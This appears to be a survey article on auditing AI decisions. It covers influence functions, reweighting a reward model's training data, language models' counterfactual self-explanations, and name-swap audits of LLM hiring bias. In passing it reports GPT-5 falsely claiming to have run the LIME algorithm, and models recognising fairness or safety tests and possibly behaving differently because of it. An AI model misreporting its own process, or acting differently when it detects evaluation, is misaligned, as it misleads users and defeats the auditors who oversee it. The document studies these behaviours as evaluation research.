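| Film reviews: positive or negative | 6,920 | 151 / 303 | 78% / 79% | 78% / 72% |
| Essays: top grade or not | 11,678 | 134 / 135 | 12% / 9% | 11% / 8% |
| Emotion: joy or sadness | 9,025 | 345 / 327 | 91% / 83% | 91% / 71% |
| Hate speech or not | 9,632 | 415 / 239 | 67% / 53% | 60% / 44% |
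| Tweets: positive or negative | 18,000 | 177 / 569 | 99% / 90% | 91% / 68% |

The average set contained between 1% and 4% of the training data, but many had only tens of examples. Some high-confidence predictions also depended on small sets, so set size gives an auditor information beyond the model's confidence.

Yang and colleagues say that retraining almost always confirmed the flip, but about a quarter of the proposed sets failed for the BERT tweet classifier. The simpler algorithm's sets were larger, averaging 858 tweets instead of 569, but they failed less often. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest set, and several separate sets might each flip the prediction. A student can reasonably dispute one irrelevant essay but would find it much harder to dispute 135.

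### Deriving the influence function

The estimates in the first step come from an influence function. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, set out the derivation. Give each training example i an importance aᵢ, normally 1, and let ℓᵢ(w) be the loss on that example when the model has weights w. Training looks for the weights w* that minimise the sum of aᵢℓᵢ(w). At the minimum, the slope is zero:

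Σ aᵢ∇ℓᵢ(w*) = 0

If aᵢ changes slightly, w* moves, but the slope at the new minimum is still zero. Differentiating with respect to aᵢ therefore gives

∇ℓᵢ(w*) + H · dw*/daᵢ = 0, so dw*/daᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w*)

H is the Hessian matrix, which records how fast the slope of the loss with respect to each weight changes as each weight changes. It describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around the minimum. The sharper the curve, the less one example can move the weights, so the formula divides by the curvature, which for a matrix means multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹.

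For any output φ, such as the probability of a positive review, the chain rule then gives the influence of example i:

dφ/daᵢ = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*)

Removing the example lowers aᵢ from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in φ is the influence with its sign reversed.

A model with one weight shows how the estimate works and why it can be inaccurate. Suppose the model predicts the same number w for every input, trains on the values 1, 2 and 6, and has a loss of ½(w − y)² on each value y. The best w is the mean, 3. The curvature is 1 for each example, or 3 in total, and the slope of the loss on the last example is 3 − 6 = −3. The influence of that example on w is −(−3)/3 = 1, so removing it should lower w from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in the example's importance to its complete removal, which is a large change when there are only three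 examples. With 1,000 examples, the estimated change in w for this model would be off by 0.1%.

### Why the estimate is unreliable in deep networks

The loss of Yang and colleagues' classifiers is shaped like a bowl, with a single minimum and an upward curve in every direction. The loss of a deep network does not have this shape. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can leave the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in some directions and the formula would have to divide by zero. Developers also usually stop training before the network reaches a minimum. In addition, the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries.

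Engineers therefore approximate the Hessian and add a small constant to the curvature, which is called damping. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theoretical objections. With damping, the formula no longer estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining. That effect also varies with the randomness of training, and measuring one example at a time can miss what a group of examples does together. If a training set contains ten copies of a misleading review, removing any one of them may change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the estimate can fail whenever retraining would move the weights far.

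Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the estimates work in small GPT-2-style language models. They chose a grammatical pattern, such as the reflexive in "the boy hurt himself", and trained one model on all the text and another with the sentences containing that pattern removed. They kept the test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second did not, because the removed sentences probably explained the difference. They then paired each test sentence with an ungrammatical version and ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the grammatical one.

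The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", 51% for two other patterns and only 30% for reflexives. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, scored 100% on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on most other tests. For facts, at most 35% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves, such as Paris and France. For the model trained on Wikipedia, many influential sentences mentioned only one.

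Despite these scores, the remaining sentences may still have had some influence. A model might learn about "the boy hurt himself" partly from "the boy hurt his knee", and Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were related in a similar way. They also cite a parallel study by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern itself lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. An auditor can therefore use the top-ranked sentences as leads, but shouldn't assume they include the evidence she would expect.

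*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, instead drops the assumption that training ends at a minimum. It differentiates through the entire training run, following the effect of each example's importance from one training step to the next. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the resulting predictions match the effects of removing training data almost perfectly. The calculation takes about as much computation as training the model again and must be repeated for each decision.

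*MAGIC* suits an audit because it holds the randomness of training fixed and predicts how the particular model that made the decision would have turned out without certain examples. Most other methods try to predict how a newly trained model would behave on average without those examples.

### Replacing the Hessian with nearby weights

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by sampling many settings of the weights near the trained ones. They give each setting a probability proportional to

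exp(−Σ ℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours weights with a low training loss, and the second keeps the samples close to the trained weights w*. The influence of example i is then the change in the average value of φ across the samples when the example counts slightly more. This works out as a covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together:

influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), φ(w))

This happens because giving an example more importance makes the settings that fit it well more probable. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average φ rises. In the one-weight model, with γ set to zero, the sampled weights follow a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1/3. Higher weights fit the value 6 better. The covariance between the loss on that value and w is −1, so the influence is 1, as before. In a deep network, the two methods can differ, but the covariance still exists where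 the loss is flat.

To collect the samples, a program takes small training steps, adds random noise to each and pulls the weights back towards w*. After each step, it records the loss on every training example and every query. The method works on any network trainable with gradients, whereas EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the Hessian, supports only certain kinds of layer.

The researchers tested both methods on a network with about two million weights that classifies small photographs. They trained 100 networks on random subsets of the data and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual losses. The sampling method did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones. But when they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the scores of all the methods rose and fell together by large amounts. Kreer and colleagues conclude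 that either this test is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

The results were worse for language. On Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the correlation was 0.22 for EK-FAC, 0.20 for a simpler method that compares gradients, and 0.11 for the sampling method, even with the best of the many sampling settings they tried. They blame the sampling, which they don't yet know how to tune for language models.

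The researchers also applied the method to Pythia-2.8B, which is 200 times larger. It linked individual words in one text to related words in another, such as "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". On the largest models, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of texts and queries. Retraining models of this size took more compute than the researchers had, so nobody knows whether removing the linked text would have changed the predictions. The links are plausible, but a method that only measured similarity of meaning would produce them too.

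### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, extend the same calculation to other changes in the data and other properties of the model. Let q be the original mix of training data and q′ another source, such as computer code. The perturbed mix is (1 − h)q + hq′, where h is small. The susceptibility of a property φ is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

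Here ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over nearby weights, L and L′ are the losses on the original data and the new source, and nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. If the new source is one example and φ is the loss on one query, the susceptibility is essentially the influence that Kreer and colleagues calculate.

Baker and colleagues studied a small language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each head, they defined φ as the rise in the model's loss when only that head's parameters varied. They measured how each head would respond to extra weight on each of thousands of words and word fragments, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the results.

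The strongest pattern accounted for at least 95% of the variation and was much the same for every head. It mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second pattern accounted for less than 2%, but it picked out the five heads of the model's induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. For example, the circuit helps the model predict "Art" when "Prior" appears again after an earlier "Prior Art". Earlier research had identified these five heads by other means, and the pattern matched that result in all four training runs.

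A match of this kind is only a correlation. To test it, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reversed the calculation by choosing a change in the heads and solving for the change in the training data that should produce it. The induction circuit formed earlier when they gave more weight to the text associated with it, and later or not at all when they gave that text less weight.

### Removing a bias from a reward model

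In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried the reverse calculation on a much larger model, a reward model with a practical fault. Reward models score a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. They learn from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, and they often learn to favour long answers with headings and lists, whatever their content.

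The researchers trained a reward model with 9 billion weights on 74,508 such pairs. RM-Bench, a benchmark for this bias, tests whether a reward model prefers the correct answer. In its Easy part, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In the Normal part, the two answers have the same style, and in the Hard part, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The model chose correctly in 87.6% of the Easy cases but only 42.4% of the Hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

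They then measured how the loss on each part would respond to extra weight on each training pair. Their target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. The new weights for the pairs were

ρ = 1 + α χ⁺ dμ

where dμ is the target, α sets the strength of the change and χ⁺, the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, picks the smallest reweighting that should achieve it. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight. For these, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, so the model trained on the opposite of the recorded judgment. Finally, they retrained the model on the reweighted data. A second version set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question.

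| Accuracy | Original | One target for all subjects | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With a single target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 percentage points to 17. The model became less biased but no more accurate overall, because it lost about as much on Easy as it gained on Hard. The gain on Hard was 36 points for chat and almost nothing for code.

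This test of prediction is encouraging but incomplete. The susceptibilities correctly predicted the direction of the two large changes but not their size, because the reweighting was far too strong for a formula that describes tiny changes, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy on Normal also fell slightly, although the reweighting was meant to lower the loss there. The researchers chose the target and strength after trying several, and they used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, when making those choices.

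The best evidence comes from a side effect of the method, which lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless questions that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers restored the weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard remained. The original model had evidently learned much of its preference for helpful answers over refusals from those pairs. This finding is useful to an auditor because it connects a behavior to particular examples, and retraining confirms the connection.

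The new weights also worked on other models without being recalculated. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model from the same family and by 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a model from a different family. The method therefore seems to detect something about the data, although not all models learn from it in the same way.

In a smaller experiment, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate grids in which filled squares form an unbroken path from bottom to top (*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*). The susceptibilities suggested that the network would learn about paths more easily from grids with fewer filled squares. When the researchers retrained it, adding sparse grids sped up the learning and adding fuller ones slowed it down. Again, the experiment confirmed the direction of the predicted effect but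 not its size.

### What an audit would need

If a loan model penalises debt, an auditor could use these methods to look for the past customers whose records contributed most to the penalty. She could then check whether those records contain mistakes or all come from one branch or one unusual year. An influential example isn't necessarily wrong, as Yang and colleagues point out, so someone still has to judge whether it belongs in the data.

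The auditor needs the training data and the weights, and for a method like *MAGIC* she must also be able to reproduce the training run. The computing power needed depends on the model. For the BERT film-review classifier, the simpler search took three seconds for all 872 test reviews, and the more thorough one took ten minutes. Retraining a logistic regression to confirm a flip also takes little computing power. For the reward model, measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, and each target then required a full retraining. Kreer and colleagues report that methods covering a large language model's entire training text can need 87 terabytes of storage for their index.

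Cases like the Vienna phone contract also face a legal obstacle, because the influential examples would be other customers' records, which the person affected by the decision might never see. A supervisory authority or court that received those records could still have an expert remove them from the training data and retrain the model.

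## Language models asked for their own counterfactuals

An auditor can ask a language model what would have changed its decision instead of searching for the answer. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as likely to develop heart disease. His doctor asks what would have produced a low-risk rating, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual. It has the same form as the output of the 2017 method, but that method runs the model on each candidate input, while a language model can reply without testing the changed input.

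*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3, to see how often such replies are true and how close they come to the smallest change.

### Three tables small enough to check completely

Nobody can try every possible edit of a free text, so the smallest edit that flips a decision is usually unknown. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by building three small tables that contain every combination of a few values:

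- Income: 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which make 1,920 people.
- House prices: 20 floor areas, five numbers of bedrooms, four of bathrooms and four of floors, which make 1,600 houses.
- Heart disease: 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, which make 1,936 patients.

A program turned each row of the data into a short description and asked the model to choose between two answers, such as whether a house cost more or less than $1.5 million. The answers for all the rows make up the model's complete decision boundary. They don't have to be right about real houses, because a counterfactual describes the model. For every row, the program then asked the model to revise the description so that it would give the opposite answer. To check the revision, the researchers only had to look up the prediction the model had already made for the revised row in a separate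 conversation.

They measured distance as the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range (Gower's distance):

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows at opposite extremes. Validity is the share of replies that flip the prediction. Excess distance is how much further the reply lies from the original than the nearest row with the opposite prediction, averaged over the valid replies only. Exact match is the share of all replies that equal a nearest row with the opposite prediction.

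One house in the table had 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, valued it above $1.5 million. When asked for a cheaper version, it proposed 2,000 square feet, one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the area changed by 6,000/9,500, or 0.63 of its range. The bathrooms and floors changed by 0.67 and 0.33 of their ranges, which gives a distance of (0.63 + 0 + 0.67 + 0.33)/4 = 0.41.

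Suppose the table showed that the model already puts the house below $1.5 million at 6,000 square feet, with nothing else changed, and that no closer row flips the prediction. The smallest distance would then be 0.21/4 = 0.05, and the excess distance would be 0.36. The reply would be valid, but it would wrongly suggest that the house also needed fewer bathrooms and floors.

### Too far or not far enough

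The researchers asked for any revision that would flip the answer and, in a separate request, for the smallest such revision. The second request included instructions for calculating the revision's distance from the original.

| Data | Request | Validity, average of seven models | Validity, o3 | Excess distance, o3 | Exact match, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 100% | 0.16 | 4.3% |
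| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 50% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 100% | 0.42 | 0% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 40% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 100% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 32% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

When asked for any change that would flip its prediction, o3 always succeeded, but on the heart data it overshot by half the span of the table. To move the prediction for a house above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the table 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most replies stopped short of the decision boundary. Across all models and tables, exact matches averaged 2.9% when any change was allowed and 14.9% when the smallest was requested.

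The small excess distances in the table overstate how well the models did, because they exclude every reply that failed. A tiny edit flips the prediction only if the row was already close to the boundary.

Someone who knew only that bigger houses cost more would produce much the same pattern. Turning a cottage into a mansion almost certainly raises the prediction above $1.5 million, and adding 500 square feet almost certainly doesn't. The replies therefore reveal little about where this model's decision boundary lies.

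### Three possible causes

The task would be impossible if the boundary moved from one run to the next. To test whether it did, Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, with more randomness in its answers. The predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the replies that had failed still failed under all 50 wordings. An unstable boundary therefore explains few of the failures, at least for this model and this table.

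Four of the models may also have failed partly because they calculated distances poorly, but that can't explain why o3 failed. In 1,000 multiple-choice questions about which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was always right and the two DeepSeek reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time. The other four models scored between 58% and 72%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The remaining explanation is that the models did not predict their own behavior. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer. The model reasoned about house prices in general, as if someone else were going to judge the revised house. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan in which it had to propose a revision, predict its own answer, adjust the revision and repeat this for at least five candidates. Validity on the house data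 rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

In one of these traces, the model considered a house of 10,000 square feet and decided that 9,500 would bring it below $1.5 million, "based on my internal model". That would be true only if the boundary happened to run between those two sizes. (The trace also gives the distance as 0.053, because the model forgot to average over the four features. The correct figure is 0.013.)

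This last explanation has the least direct support, since it rests on one model's traces, and a written trace may not match the calculation behind an answer. But it is consistent with Mayne and colleagues' point that standard training doesn't reward a language model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

### Larger and newer models

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reported much better results for large models. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to flip their own classification of a text by editing it as little as possible. The models classified whether a film review was positive and, in a second task, whether one statement followed from another. For film reviews, the share of edits that flipped the classification rose from 4% for the smallest Llama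 model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. The share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

These models are no newer than o3, so the study shows the effect of size rather than of recent progress. The task is also easier in one respect, because anyone can make a bad review positive by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without knowing anything about the model that will classify it. Kalyvas and colleagues could not measure excess distance, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip the model's answer on a whole review. They instead measured how much of the text stayed the same, and the trade-off partly reappeared. When the largest Qwen model had to list the words responsible for its decision and then change only those, its edited reviews stayed closer to the originals, but the share that flipped its answer fell from 94% to 83%. The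 edits also overlapped more with the words that human readers had marked as important, so an auditor who judged them by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less reliable ones.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to decide whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops, and then change a field so that the decision would flip. The models' counterfactuals were valid 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for methods that ran the model on altered records. CERTA, one of these methods, scored 100%, as expected for a method that copies values from another record until the decision flips.

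The researchers also asked the models how they had produced their explanations. GPT-5 usually claimed, falsely, to have run LIME, an algorithm that queries a model on many altered inputs. In several replies it called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and made clear that it had not run the full algorithm.

### Do self-explanations help anyone predict a model?

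A model may be unable to locate its boundary and still give a useful account of what matters to it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Two of the researchers had also worked on the boundary study. A second model, the predictor, saw a case and the first model's answer, and had to predict the first model's answer to a similar case from the same dataset. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removed:

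(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped.

Much of this help doesn't require self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3.0 points for the other four families. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible argument for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it. The drop was small but occurred in all five families, which suggests that the models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

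Between 5% and 15% of the explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The explanation gave no indication that sex affected the decision, which is the kind of fact an auditor most needs to find. This doesn't seem to be the usual pattern, since changes of sex or race in the income task were no more likely than other changes to make an explanation misleading.

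People seem to gain less from these explanations than other models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The accuracy gain is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Hong and Roth count the result as evidence that explanations help, but an auditor may be worse off if explanations make them much more confident and hardly more accurate.

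### Training a model to predict itself

If models fail because their training doesn't reward self-prediction, developers could add that reward. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did so in *Would this change your answer?*, using a large set of real counterfactual experiments. In one, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

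From thousands of such experiments, the researchers built yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a model's behavior. They also asked models whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer. Without training, the small model Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, while the larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. Training on other edits improved both, though unevenly. When a user's stated opinion had changed the answer, the small model now correctly reported this in 82% of cases and the large one in only 11%.

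The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that only read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior as well as Qwen3-8B did. The trained models had evidently learned facts about behavior that any observer could learn.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found signs of a closer connection between a model's explanations and its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how removing a hint would affect its answers, using examples of its behavior from before the training. The training also shifted that behavior slightly, making some examples outdated. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behavior 79% of the time on exam questions, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. This happened only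 when the training also held the model's behavior close to the original.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Guo and colleagues removed one known cue at a time in three narrow tasks, while Karvonen and colleagues used many kinds of edit. Together, the results suggest that training can make a model's reports about itself more accurate, but they don't yet suggest that asking the model is better than asking a well-informed outsider.

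### Running the model again

For most audits, it matters less than it seems whether a model has self-knowledge, because the auditor can test a self-generated counterfactual. She gives the model the revised case in a new conversation and checks whether the answer changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that one run isn't enough, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected 30 responses to each version. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less.

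A few more queries can also correct an overshoot. DeepSeek's cheaper house differed from the original in area, bathrooms and floors. Testing each change alone and each pair of changes would take six queries and show whether the smaller area was enough by itself. If it was, at most four more queries, each halving the remaining interval, would find the area at which the prediction switches, assuming that it switches only once. Ten queries, each repeated a few times, would therefore replace a vague reply with a much smaller counterfactual that the auditor has checked. They wouldn't prove that it is the smallest possible one, because Mayne, Kearns and colleagues needed all 1,600 rows to establish that.

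Teofili and colleagues automated a similar idea. Their program, ELLMER, prompts the model in three ways to list the features that mattered, keeps those that appear most often in its answers and searches for a counterfactual among them. With CERTA as the search method, the counterfactuals were always valid, as in CERTA's full search, but took much less computation to find.

Starting the search from the features listed in a model's answer is risky because the search may never test an important feature that the answer omits, such as the sex of the people in GPT-5.2's dilemma. An auditor who suspects that a protected attribute matters should change it herself, regardless of the model's answer.

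Some questions can't be tested with a clean edit. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it recognised, but didn't mention, that it was in a safety test. The model's own account may then be one of the few leads available, but its record on questions with checkable answers is a reason to treat that account cautiously.

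## Language models screening job applicants: changing one detail of the prompt or the reasoning

To test whether an applicant's name affects a language model's hiring decisions, an auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and compare the decisions. This counterfactual test doesn't require asking the model to explain itself. Economists use the same design, called a correspondence audit, to measure discrimination by human employers.

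Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran the test on 111 real résumés from IT workers. They gave each résumé names typical of Black or White, male or female applicants, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt included little other context, the interview rates of Black and White applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

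The gaps grew when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included a description of Meta. These gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but a gap returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

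The largest gap was 12 points, and all the gaps favoured Black applicants over White applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. An auditor should test the prompt the employer uses, because a model that passes with one prompt can fail with another.

### Newer models and larger tests

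In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models to behave well may explain the reversal, but they didn't test this, and they tested only one older model.

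In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on 12 basic profiles for each task. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically reliable difference. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

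This is encouraging, but their prompts were minimal, and the open models in Karvonen and Marks's test also looked fair until the prompts became realistic. Vohra and Ravikiran's test could also have missed a small bias. When they planted known disparities in the triage rankings, their analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

### Flips, gaps and repeated runs

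A gap in interview rates says little about how often the name changed an individual decision. GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 1,396 of Gao and colleagues' pairs. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 of them and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is the difference divided by all pairs, (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12%. To check whether chance could explain the imbalance, they used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers:

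(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts of differing pairs. The result is about 186, whereas chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20. GPT-3.5 therefore favoured White names overall, although it favoured the other name in almost a third of the differing pairs.

A model can have no overall gap and still change its decisions with the name, if the changes in each direction cancel out. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern in nearly one million résumé summaries. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same under different names, but the evaluative language varied, mostly at the extremes. When a second model made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions. An audit that measures only the overall gap might miss this instability.

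Some decisions flip by chance rather than because of the name. A model that accepts an application half the time will give different answers to the same prompt in half of all pairs of runs. Gao and colleagues reduced this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely answer. But this hides how close the decision was. If a name lowers the probability of an interview from 0.51 to 0.49, the decision flips, whereas a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves it unchanged. Running each version many times at the employer's own settings measures these probabilities directly.

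### Neutral edits

An auditor also needs to know how the model responds to changes that shouldn't matter. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under four names, one for each racial group, and allowed ties. The models tied the candidates every time, but they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not clear evidence of fairness. The models may have tied the candidates because the applications were otherwise identical. They may also have recognised a test, since they described such requests as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time when asked an open question about the requests' purpose.

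The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, which lowered that rate to 2%. In these rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Rewording the instructions changed the gap between Black and White applicants by only 0.01 points when the researchers compared the two groups on the same applications. One of their checks had almost produced a false finding that Black applicants lost 0.32 points relative to White ones, because the two groups had been assigned different applications.

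### What else a name signals

In Huang and Grote's example of discrimination, only the applicant's race changes. A résumé usually has no entry for race, so an auditor has to change a signal of it instead, such as the applicant's name. A name can also suggest education, income or citizenship.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four signals of a user's race (a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit label) in 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. The models' responses to Black and White users shifted in almost the same way when the kind of signal was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.66 between different signals for the same group. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, which group got more favourable answers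 depended on the signal. A finding about names may therefore not hold for dialect.

Adding more signals makes race or gender clearer to the model but makes the cause of any difference harder to identify. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. All five models they tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite in interview decisions, where models preferred women, so a result for one hiring task may not apply to another.

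The male versions had male names, titles and pronouns, and also described the applicant with words such as "decisive" where the female versions used words such as "empathetic". To separate the effects of name and wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and combined each kind of name with each kind of wording. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate when the prompt gave the model the role of an ordinary recruiter.

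| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounts for the whole gap. An auditor who saw only the last column would have wrongly concluded that this model assigns men higher pay because of their gender. When the prompt instead described the model as a senior expert, the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect only in Llama.

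Karvonen and Marks removed the names and signalled race by membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The same difficulty arose, because colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus. To find out whether race was responsible, the researchers edited the models' activations.

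They took the average activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about White people, and used the difference to define a direction u. During each run, they moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

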